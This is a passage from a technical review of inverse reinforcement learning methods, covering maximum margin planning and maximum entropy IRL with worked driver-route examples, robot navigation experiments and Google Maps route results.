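# Inverse reinforcement learning methods compared: known dynamics, linear rewards, offline use and sample needs

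## What inverse reinforcement learning needs, and four ways to compare its methods

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour of an expert, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot. A reward function gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. Roboticists often call IRL inverse optimal control, and economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice.

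Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because people can often do a task without being able to write a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. A designer writing the reward by hand would have to weight each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify the weights, although they could drive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they think is the largest published application. Barnes and colleagues fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

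The best-known methods include maximum margin planning (2006), maximum entropy IRL (2008), relative entropy IRL (2011), guided cost learning and generative adversarial imitation learning (both 2016), and learning perceptual rewards from video (from about 2016). They differ greatly in what they need besides demonstrations.

### The decision problem

Nearly all of these methods describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. Its dynamics are the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The MDP also has a distribution of starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$.

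A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The policy's value is the average discounted total reward along its trajectories. In IRL, the learner gets a set of the expert's trajectories instead of the reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains those trajectories. In the classical version, the learner also knows all the transition probabilities.

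Many methods keep the search manageable by assuming a linear reward, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ features that the designer chose in advance, and $w$ is the list of weights to find. Adding up the features along trajectories gives

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$, called the policy's feature expectation, is how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward under every choice of weights. If $w$ has length at most 1 and two policies' feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, the policies' values differ by at most $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng use this inequality to guarantee performance close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward,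 but they don't guarantee recovering that reward.

For example, a driver chooses among three routes, each with two features, time and toll, and an observer records ten trips.

| Route | Time | Toll | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over ten trips | 2.3 | 0.8 | |

Each route is one whole trajectory, with no discounting and no chance events on the way. The average time is (7×2 + 2×3 + 1×3)/10 = 2.3 and the average toll is (7×1 + 2×0 + 1×1)/10 = 0.8, so the estimated feature expectation is (2.3, 0.8). A policy that matches both averages has to choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because the two averages and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determine all three. In larger problems, several policies can usually produce the same feature expectations, a possibility that Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018)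 point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, all three routes earn the same, so every policy is optimal, including the driver's. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this kind of problem degeneracy, where a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal.

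Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the trips. Suppose the driver's reward falls by $a$ for each unit of time and by $b$ for each unit of toll. The total fall is $2a + b$ on route A, $3a$ on B and $3a + b$ on C, so A is strictly best whenever $a$ is positive and $b$ is smaller than $a$. Seven trips on A therefore fit a driver who barely notices tolls ($b = 0.1a$) and one who minds them a fair amount ($b = 0.5a$) equally well. But if the toll on A rises from 1 to 3, the first driver stays on A and the second moves to B.

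The remaining three trips cause a different difficulty. Routes B and C can be optimal alongside A only if all three cost the same. Equal costs for A and C force $a = 0$, and equal costs for A and B force $b = a$. So the only linear reward that makes all ten demonstrations optimal is zero, which is useless. An IRL method needs both an allowance for imperfect choices and a rule for picking one reward out of many. Early methods preferred the reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. Osa and colleagues report that most later methods use the principle of maximum entropy. Neither rule adds evidence about what the driver wants, and since 2021 theorists have studied which further data would provide it.

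### Copying the expert without a reward

An expert's behaviour can be copied without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from the states in the demonstrations. It needs no model of the dynamics and no trials, so it is the obvious baseline for any IRL method that has to work from recorded data.

Its weakness is drift, because it learns only from states that the expert visited. A small error takes the cloned policy slightly outside those states, where it has fewer examples to go on, so its next error is likely to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting trajectory as moving steadily away from the expert's. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites the classic bound from Ross and colleagues' 2011 work. An error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total loss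 of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because roughly $\epsilon T$ mistakes occur and each can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With one mistake per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, isolated mistakes would spoil about 0.1 steps on average, and compounding ones up to about 10.

Foster and colleagues qualified this argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They prove that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with a logarithmic loss can be independent of task length, provided that the total reward has a fixed range and the policy class is not too complex. If the total reward can grow with the number of steps and the expert's policy is stochastic, quadratic dependence on task length is unavoidable without a further condition, roughly that the policy can recover from its mistakes. Cloning is therefore worth trying despite the risk of drift.

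A reward can help because it also scores states that the expert never reached. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the learner in a random direction. The grid had 64 square regions, and only a few carried reward. Their IRL algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrated trajectories, far fewer than the rules that copied the expert's actions needed. One of those rules repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else, which is a weak form of cloning. The comparison also favours IRL because the algorithm could call an exact planner that already had the grid's transition probabilities. This reduced the number of demonstrations it needed, since it did not have to learn from them how the grid responds to a move.

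### Four questions for every method

Trade-offs of this kind are easy to miss when a paper reports only one type of requirement. They become clearer when we compare methods on four points: what the method must know about the dynamics, whether the reward must be linear, whether the method can run offline on previously recorded data, and how many samples it uses.

Learners can have different degrees of knowledge about the dynamics. With a known model, the learner has the transition probabilities and can calculate what any policy would do. A simulator returns a next state for any action tried. It may not reveal the probabilities, but the learner can sample from it for as long as computing time allows. A learned model is an estimate of the dynamics fitted to data, and it is least reliable where the data are sparse. Bare logs provide the least information. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline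 RL and IRL*, defines the offline dataset as a fixed collection of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The learner cannot try a different action to see what it would have led to.

A model-based method uses an explicit description of the dynamics, given or learned, and a model-free method does not. This distinction is separate from whether a method is offline. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats online and offline as two problem settings, and model-free and model-based as two classes of algorithm that occur in both. For example, Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, makes each update from a state, an action and one observed next state, without using the transition probabilities. The next state may come from a robot, a simulator or an old log. But Rawat and Rust note that Q-learning is only certain to converge if it samples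 every state-action pair infinitely often, and a log may lack some pairs because it contains only the actions taken by the policy that produced it (the behaviour policy).

How much a linear reward can express depends heavily on the features. Abbeel and Ng observe that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a linear reward can represent any reward. With fewer features, linearity limits which rewards can be represented. For example, a driver who particularly resents paying for a slow trip has a preference about time multiplied by toll, which weights on time and toll alone cannot express in general. The designer can add the product as a third feature, but must first recognize that it is needed. Osa and colleagues hold that complex robot tasks such as manipulation need nonlinear rewards, and that these are harder to learn.

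Whether IRL is offline depends on two steps, because IRL produces a reward and most users want a policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which is to recover the reward and then run standard reinforcement learning on it. If the second step takes place on a physical robot, the procedure as a whole is not offline, even if the reward was learned entirely from logs. The first step can also require trials. In the generic loop that Osa and colleagues describe, the learner proposes a reward, improves a policy under it, compares the states and actions that this policy visits with the expert's, and adjusts the reward. Each round therefore needs the visits of a new policy, which the learner can compute if it has a known model of the dynamics. Otherwise, it must run the policy or estimate the visits from data collected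 with other policies.

Sample counts need splitting as well, into demonstrations, environment trials and planner calls. Abbeel and Ng bound two of the three separately. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value with probability $1 - \delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, while the number of planner calls is at most of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$. For two features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the first formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations. That is a worst-case figure. In their driving simulator they used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles, ran 30 rounds of the algorithm with a planner call in each, and judged by inspection that it had picked up every style.

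Planner calls require computation but no data. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest planning algorithm takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic operations for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. On a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, that is about a billion operations per sweep, unless the program considers only the neighbouring cells that each move can reach. Environment trials on a physical robot take real time, and each one may break something.

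### The 2018 table and its missing axis

Osa and colleagues sort IRL methods by two of these questions. In abridged form, with method names in place of their citations, their table looks like this:

| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | Relative entropy IRL | Feature expectation matching, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy IRL |
| Nonlinear reward | Guided cost learning, generative adversarial imitation learning | Boosted and neural network versions of the margin approach, Gaussian process IRL |

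Most entries in the full table are model-based. According to the survey, model-based methods use data more efficiently but depend on a model that can be very difficult to learn, while model-free methods can handle unknown, nonlinear dynamics but must sample many trajectories.

The classification is least settled in the model-free, nonlinear cell. Osa and colleagues put guided cost learning there but classify it as model-based elsewhere in the same survey. Both labels have some basis, since the method needs a black-box simulator and no explicit model of the dynamics, but its policy update fits local approximations of the dynamics to the sampled trajectories. The cell also includes generative adversarial imitation learning, with a footnote because it does not recover a reward function and so is not fully an IRL method.

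The table has no offline axis, and a reader looking for a method that works on logged data could easily mistake the model-free column for one. Both methods in that column's nonlinear cell draw new trajectories from the current policy at every iteration, so they sample the dynamics instead of specifying them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis include an online/offline column in their list of reviewed papers, where they mark the 2016 adversarial method and the 2016 IRL method as online and four IRL methods from 2022 to 2024 as offline. Because each paper gets a single label, the column does not separate learning a reward offline from obtaining a policy offline.

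## 2000 to 2006: maximum margin planning and its need for a planner

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that the dynamics were known. Ng and Russell described three of them in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two start from the expert's complete policy. One of these finds a separate reward for every state, and the other finds a linear reward over a state space that may be infinite. The third starts from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to what an observer usually has.

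To see where the dynamics come in, relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let $V$ list the value of the expert's policy from each state. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition for the expert to be optimal when the reward depends only on the state:

$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V \quad \text{in every state, for every action } a.$$

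The next state after the expert's action must be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after any alternative. Checking this requires the transition probabilities of actions the expert never chose, which more demonstrations by the same expert will not reveal. To rule out a reward of zero everywhere, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the others. This makes the search a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

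Abbeel and Ng replaced the full policy with its feature expectations. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, beginning with a random one. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin. A planner computes the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds it to the list. When the margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

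Their bound on demonstrations covers only the error in estimating the expert's feature averages. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature in turn. This inequality limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to stray from the true mean. The bound does not depend on the number of states, so on their grid of 16,384 cells only the 64 features matter.

Matching feature expectations has a drawback, which Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out: the learner does almost as well as the expert, and also almost as badly. They recast the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the learner picks a mixture of policies $\psi$ and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst against the expert:

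$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \big[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \big].$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectation, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. The value $v^*$ is never negative, and when it is positive the learner beats the expert under every permitted reward. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game version drove at medium speed and hit nothing. But the game version drove the same way with no expert, so its better driving came from the signs of the features, not from the demonstrations.

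Syed and Schapire also sketched a method for unknown dynamics. The learner estimates transition probabilities from the expert's trajectories, trusts them only for state-action pairs the expert visited often, and treats every other action as leading to an imaginary dead state. The number of trajectories sufficient for this method grows with the cube of the number of states. For a grid of 16,384 cells, the cube alone is over four trillion. This is a worst-case figure, but it gives some idea of how much the earlier bound depended on knowing the dynamics.

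### A margin that grows with the error

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) sought costs (negative rewards) that would make a planner reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. They did not assume that the expert was optimizing any reward in the learner's MDP. Their training set can hold many maps, each with its own features and a demonstrated path between two points, and the learned costs should carry over to new maps and goals.

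In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explained why they did not match features. On real problems, an optimal policy almost never matches the demonstrated feature totals exactly, because people are rarely optimal and do not act in the robot's simplified model. The randomized policies that do match the totals can behave very differently from one another.

Let $\xi_i$ be the demonstrated path on map $i$, and let $f_i(\xi)$ be the total of each feature along any path $\xi$. With linear costs, the path costs $w \cdot f_i(\xi)$. Maximum margin planning requires

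$$w \cdot f_i(\xi_i) \le w \cdot f_i(\xi) - L_i(\xi) \quad \text{for every path } \xi.$$

The loss $L_i(\xi)$ measures how far a path departs from the demonstration. The simplest choice counts the cells on $\xi$ that the demonstrator did not visit. The path's cost must then exceed the demonstration's by at least that count. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss that tolerates paths near the demonstration.

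Any weights that make the demonstration strictly cheapest will satisfy these constraints after multiplication by a large enough number. The margin would then mean nothing, so the method looks for the smallest weights that work. Since there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint, it also gives each demonstration a slack variable $\zeta_i$, which permits a violation at a price:

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \zeta_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i(\xi_i) \le \min_{\xi}\big[ w \cdot f_i(\xi) - L_i(\xi) \big] + \zeta_i .$$

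The constant $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between small weights and small violations. Ratliff and colleagues showed how to turn this problem into a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and the number of demonstrations, so path-planning problems are often too large for a general solver even to store.

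Their practical algorithm gives the inner minimization to a planner. Each iteration has two steps:

1. For each map, subtract the loss from the costs and run the planner. It returns the cheapest path $\xi_i^*$ under these loss-augmented costs.
2. Update the weights with step size $\alpha$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \Big( \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[ f_i(\xi_i) - f_i(\xi_i^*) \big] + \lambda w \Big).$$

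The update raises the cost of features that are more common on the planner's path and lowers the cost of those more common on the demonstrated one. Subtracting the loss during training lowers the cost of the wrong places, so the updates continue until the demonstrated path beats the alternatives by a margin. The bracket is a subgradient, which extends the idea of a gradient to convex functions with corners. With a small constant step, the weights quickly get close to the best solution, and with steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ they reach it, more slowly.

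Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a learner that receives planning problems one at a time and is shown the right path for each. If some weights $w^*$ satisfy all the margins, the total loss over $n$ problems is at most $\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so the average loss per problem falls towards zero as $n$ grows. The bound does not depend on the size of the maps.

### The three routes again

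Take the driver's routes, with time and toll of (2, 1) for A, (3, 0) for B and (3, 1) for C. Let A be the only demonstration, and let the loss be 1 for either of the other routes. If a unit of time costs $a$ and a unit of toll costs $b$, the two constraints are

$$2a + b \le 3a - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 2a + b \le 3a + b - 1,$$

or $a - b \ge 1$ and $a \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Route A then costs 2, and B and C cost 3 each.

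The subgradient method can get there in one step. Starting from zero weights, the loss-augmented costs are 0 for A and −1 for B and C. Suppose the planner breaks the tie in favour of C. A's features minus C's are (−1, 0), so a step of size 1 sets the weights to (1, 0), and all three augmented costs become 2. If the planner returns B instead, the step gives (1, −1), which puts a negative weight on tolls. Many planners cannot accept negative costs, so a simple remedy in the 2006 method is to reset negative weights to zero, which again gives (1, 0).

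B and C tie because the method learned no penalty for tolls, so the resulting planner would keep the driver on A no matter how high its toll rose.

### What the planner call needs

With three routes, a person can do the inner minimization by eye. A real map has too many paths to list, so the planner has to find the minimizing path some other way. This requires a model of where each action leads, which in a general MDP means all the transition probabilities. Szepesvári (2012) notes that a learner could estimate the dynamics from samples unrelated to the expert's, but someone still has to collect those samples.

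A known map removes most of this difficulty. Ratliff and colleagues divided the terrain into a grid in which each move leads with certainty to one of eight neighbouring cells, so the dynamics are a list of which cells touch. Shortest-path algorithms such as Dijkstra's or A* can plan on this grid, and A* also uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid searching in unpromising directions. A map of a million cells has about eight million possible moves, a modest search for a computer. The features along the returned path are also easy to add up, because the path visits each of its cells once.

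The planner must run for every demonstration in every iteration, so 300 demonstrations and 100 iterations require 30,000 planner calls. This is practical on a map, but on a robot with unknown dynamics each call would mean solving a separate reinforcement learning problem. Maximum margin planning is therefore model-based, although given a map it can learn entirely from recorded or hand-drawn paths. Researchers tested a model-free variant in 2011. Even with a known model, the method can fail on high-dimensional problems because fast exact planners are no longer available. Ratliff and colleagues state that applying their method requires an efficient planner.

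### Route planning for outdoor robots

In their first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and added smoothed versions, so that each cell also included information about its surroundings. One training path followed a road, and another on the same terrain kept to the trees as if to stay hidden. In a separate region, A* planned paths along roads after training on only the first path, and through tree cover after training on only the second. The results are images of typical behaviour, so they show that the same features can support different preferences but don't provide a success rate.

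The second experiment used laser range readings from a helicopter. The features summarized elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape. On held-out terrain the learned paths often matched the teacher's closely, and where they differed they still favoured roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared maximum margin planning with two alternatives. The first, a form of behavioural cloning, used a classifier to predict which neighbouring cell the teacher would enter next. It had the same training data, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It usually predicted 70 to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths were poor and its loss on held-out terrain was much larger. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right about 4% of the time. The second alternative learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low,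 medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The maps learned from these labels looked right, but plans made with them were significantly worse. The second comparison is more persuasive because both methods used a planner and the alternative had extra information from the labels.

### Costs that are not linear

The 2006 method assumes that a weighted sum of its features can express the right costs. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues called this arguably the method's most restrictive assumption in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, published the same year. Their extension, MMPBoost, builds new features during training. It runs the planner on the loss-augmented costs, then labels the cells on the planner's path as places where the cost should rise and those on the demonstrated path as places where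 it should fall. A classifier learns to distinguish the two groups using the original features. Its output over the whole map becomes a new feature, and the process repeats.

They tested this on a greyscale overhead image with five blurred copies of it and a constant as the only features. No weighted sum of blurred images gives a useful cost map, so the linear method learned almost uniform costs and produced nearly straight paths. MMPBoost, with small regression trees as its classifiers, came much closer to the human's paths, and the first feature it built mostly detected roads.

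Ratliff and colleagues also trained the method on logged sensor data from several kilometres of remote-controlled driving. They cut the log into 301 examples, each with a map of the area within 10 metres of the robot, and assumed that the operator had intended the path driven over the next 10 metres. After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs had a clearly lower average loss than a system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The robot did not have to try anything new during training, because the planner could use the local maps to find other possible paths.

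*Learning to Search* presents a simpler and faster family of algorithms called LEARCH. LEARCH can use any regression method to learn the logarithm of the cost, which it then exponentiates. Costs are therefore always positive, as A* requires, and can vary over a much wider range. Even with a linear function inside the exponential, LEARCH reached a good solution on a greyscale image within six iterations, while the original linear method failed to generalize.

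The main test was on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. People drew example paths on overhead images, and LEARCH turned the images into cost maps for long-range planning. On paths drawn by a team member who had not worked on these maps, the average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with a hand-engineered one. Ratliff and colleagues then ran Crusher over the same courses with different maps:

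| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

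With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further and faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. This cost is the risk that a hand-built perception system estimated from the vehicle's own sensors, not a count of accidents, and two courses are a small sample. But LEARCH maps became the programme's default in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher covered more than 600 km with them in tests that the sponsor monitored. *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain* (Silver, 2009) extended the approach to costs learned from the vehicle's onboard sensors.

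A more flexible cost function did not always help. In the Crusher work, fully nonlinear regressors often fitted the training paths better but did worse on new paths. A mostly linear function with a few regression trees added as features worked best overall.

### Demonstrators who disagree with themselves

Slack keeps the optimization solvable when demonstrations conflict, but it does not explain the conflict. The driver took A on seven of the ten trips, B on two and C on one. With a loss of 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one, and a small $\lambda$, the best weights are still 1 for time and 0 for toll. The seven trips on A need no slack. Each of the other three needs 2, because its route costs 3, while A costs 1 after the handicap of 1 is subtracted from its cost of 2. The total slack is 6, compared with 10 if both weights are zero. With the best weights, the planner will choose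 A every time.

The method does worse when the trips are split more evenly. With four trips on A, three on B and three on C, the weights (1, 0) need a total slack of 12, while zero weights still need only 10. Zero weights are optimal here, so the method returns the useless reward that the margin was supposed to exclude, even though A is still the most popular route.

Some demonstrations are impossible to reproduce even on their own. Ratliff and colleagues describe a person who draws an unnecessarily wide detour around an obstacle, across uniform grass. Any positive cost for grass gives a tighter path a lower total cost. Slack absorbs the violation, but every update still pushes the cost of grass down, which can spoil what the method learned from better examples. They therefore rescale the visit counts of the demonstrated and planned paths to the same size before comparing them, so that extra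 length alone no longer lowers costs. For small inconsistencies, they compare the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the demonstration, instead of the exact line the person drew. Both changes reduced the loss on new paths, provided the corridor was not too wide. The corridor makes the problem non-convex, so the method can settle on a poor solution, but they found this was not a concern in practice with more than a few examples.

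Later methods model the demonstrator as noisy from the start. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues compared the two approaches on Google Maps trips in nine metropolitan areas, counting a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly.

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
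| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin, linear | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum margin, a weight for every road segment | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Maximum entropy, a weight for every road segment | 49.2% | 54.0% |

With linear rewards, the margin method did no better for drivers than the hand-tuned penalties, and maximum entropy scored almost three points higher than the margin method. Giving the margin method a richer reward added about six points for drivers, more than switching methods did. But richer rewards did not consistently close the gap between the two methods. When the researchers added a neural network to the segment weights, maximum entropy led by more than three points for drivers.

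The fast planner was still useful. The best algorithm in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* assumes noisy choices for the first ten steps and then follows the highest-reward path to the destination, as maximum margin planning does throughout. This algorithm trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate.

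## 2008 to 2010: maximum entropy methods with known dynamics

Maximum entropy IRL gives every possible trajectory a probability that rises with its reward. A driver who takes the best route on seven trips out of ten therefore fits the model, and how often the driver takes each route is evidence about the driver's reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes. Like maximum margin planning, it needs known dynamics, but it has to sum over all possible paths instead of finding the best one.

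### A probability for every path

Ziebart and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's average feature totals. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some paths without support from the demonstrated feature totals.

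Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome. Let $f(\xi)$ be the feature totals along path $\xi$, and let $\tilde f$ be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is

$$\max_P \; -\sum_{\xi} P(\xi)\log P(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) f(\xi) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) = 1.$$

The standard way to solve this attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a vector $w$ for the features and a number $\nu$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative for each $P(\xi)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\xi) - 1 + w \cdot f(\xi) + \nu = 0$, and therefore

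$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}.$$

The multipliers $w$ are the weights of a linear reward. $Z(w)$ is the partition function, the sum over all paths that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.72. If all the weights double, the model therefore describes a driver with the same preferences who follows them more consistently.

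It remains to find the weights. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations and its gradient are

$$L(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w) f(\xi).$$

The gradient of $L$ is the demonstrated feature average minus the average expected under the model. If the demonstrations contain more motorway driving than the model predicts, the weight on motorways rises. $L$ is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. At the maximum the two averages are equal, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of matching the expert's performance under any reward that is linear in those features.

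### Fitting the ten trips

The driver took route A seven times, B twice and C once. With a cost of $a$ per unit of time and $b$ per unit of toll, C's cost is $a$ higher than A's and $b$ higher than B's. Under the model, A is therefore $e^a$ times as likely as C, and B is $e^b$ times as likely as C. To reproduce the trips, these ratios must be 7 and 2, so $a = \ln 7 = 1.946$ and $b = \ln 2 = 0.693$.

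| Route | Total cost | $e^{-\text{cost}}$ | Probability | Probability if A's toll rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.585 | 1/98 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| B | 5.838 | 1/343 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| C | 6.531 | 1/686 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A gradient method reaches the same costs, but it first moves the toll cost in the wrong direction. With zero weights, all three routes are equally likely, so the expected time is 2.67 and the expected toll is 0.67. The demonstrated averages are 2.3 and 0.8. The first step therefore gives time a positive cost but tolls a negative one, because the driver paid more in tolls than a random choice would. As the cost of time grows, the model assigns more trips to A, which has a toll. With a time cost of 1.946 and a toll cost of zero, the expected toll would be 0.89, which is above the demonstrated 0.8, so the gradient pushes the toll cost up.

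The margin solution assigns no cost to tolls and stays the same no matter how the three trips that avoided A are split between B and C. The maximum entropy fit uses that split to estimate the toll cost, so it makes B the most likely choice if A's toll rises to 3.

This sensitivity is a drawback when data are scarce. If one of the two trips on B had been on C instead, the fitted toll cost would be −0.693, which describes a driver who likes paying tolls. Two free weights can reproduce any split among these three routes in which each has at least one trip, so the exact fit is not evidence for the model.

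### Summing over paths without listing them

The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot compute $Z$ by listing them. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by working with states. The model's expected features equal $\sum_s D(s)\,\phi(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. Two passes over the states give these visits for a reward $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$:

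1. The backward pass starts with $Z(s) = 1$ at the end of the trajectory and works towards the start, computing
$$Z(s,a) = e^{R(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a).$$
The transition probabilities $T$ enter here for the first time.
2. The ratio $\pi(a \mid s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s)$ gives the policy. This step needs no transition probabilities.
3. The forward pass starts with the probabilities of the initial states, $D_1(s)$, and follows the policy:
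$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \sum_a D_t(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$
The transition probabilities enter here for the second time.
4. Adding $D_t(s)$ over all time steps gives $D(s)$, and with it the gradient.

Both uses of $T$ cover every available action, including ones the expert never took. The program repeats both passes each time it updates the weights. On a road map, each action leads to one known segment, so each sum over next states has a single term.

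Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show why the backward pass adds up paths instead of looking for the best one. Three equally good paths lead to a destination. Paths 1 and 2 share a first turn and separate later, while path 3 begins with a different turn. The shared turn leads to two paths, so its $Z$ is twice as large, the model takes it with probability two thirds, and each path gets a probability of one third. Some Bayesian IRL methods instead score each action by its best continuation. The two turns then get equal scores, so path 3 gets a probability of one half and paths 1 and 2 get one quarter each. These probabilities change on the return trip, because the same paths branch differently in that direction.

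The sum can also be infinite. Suppose a driver at a junction can leave for the destination or first go round either of two blocks, each with a reward of $-c$. There are $2^n$ ways to make $n$ loops, and each loop multiplies a path's weight by $e^{-c}$, so the total is finite only if $2e^{-c}$ is below 1, or $c > 0.693$. At $c = 0.5$, the total is infinite even though each loop lowers the driver's reward. The general condition depends on the matrix of exponentiated rewards for all moves between non-destination states. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues prove that the training loss is finite when this matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, and infinite when it is above 1.

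### When an action has an uncertain outcome

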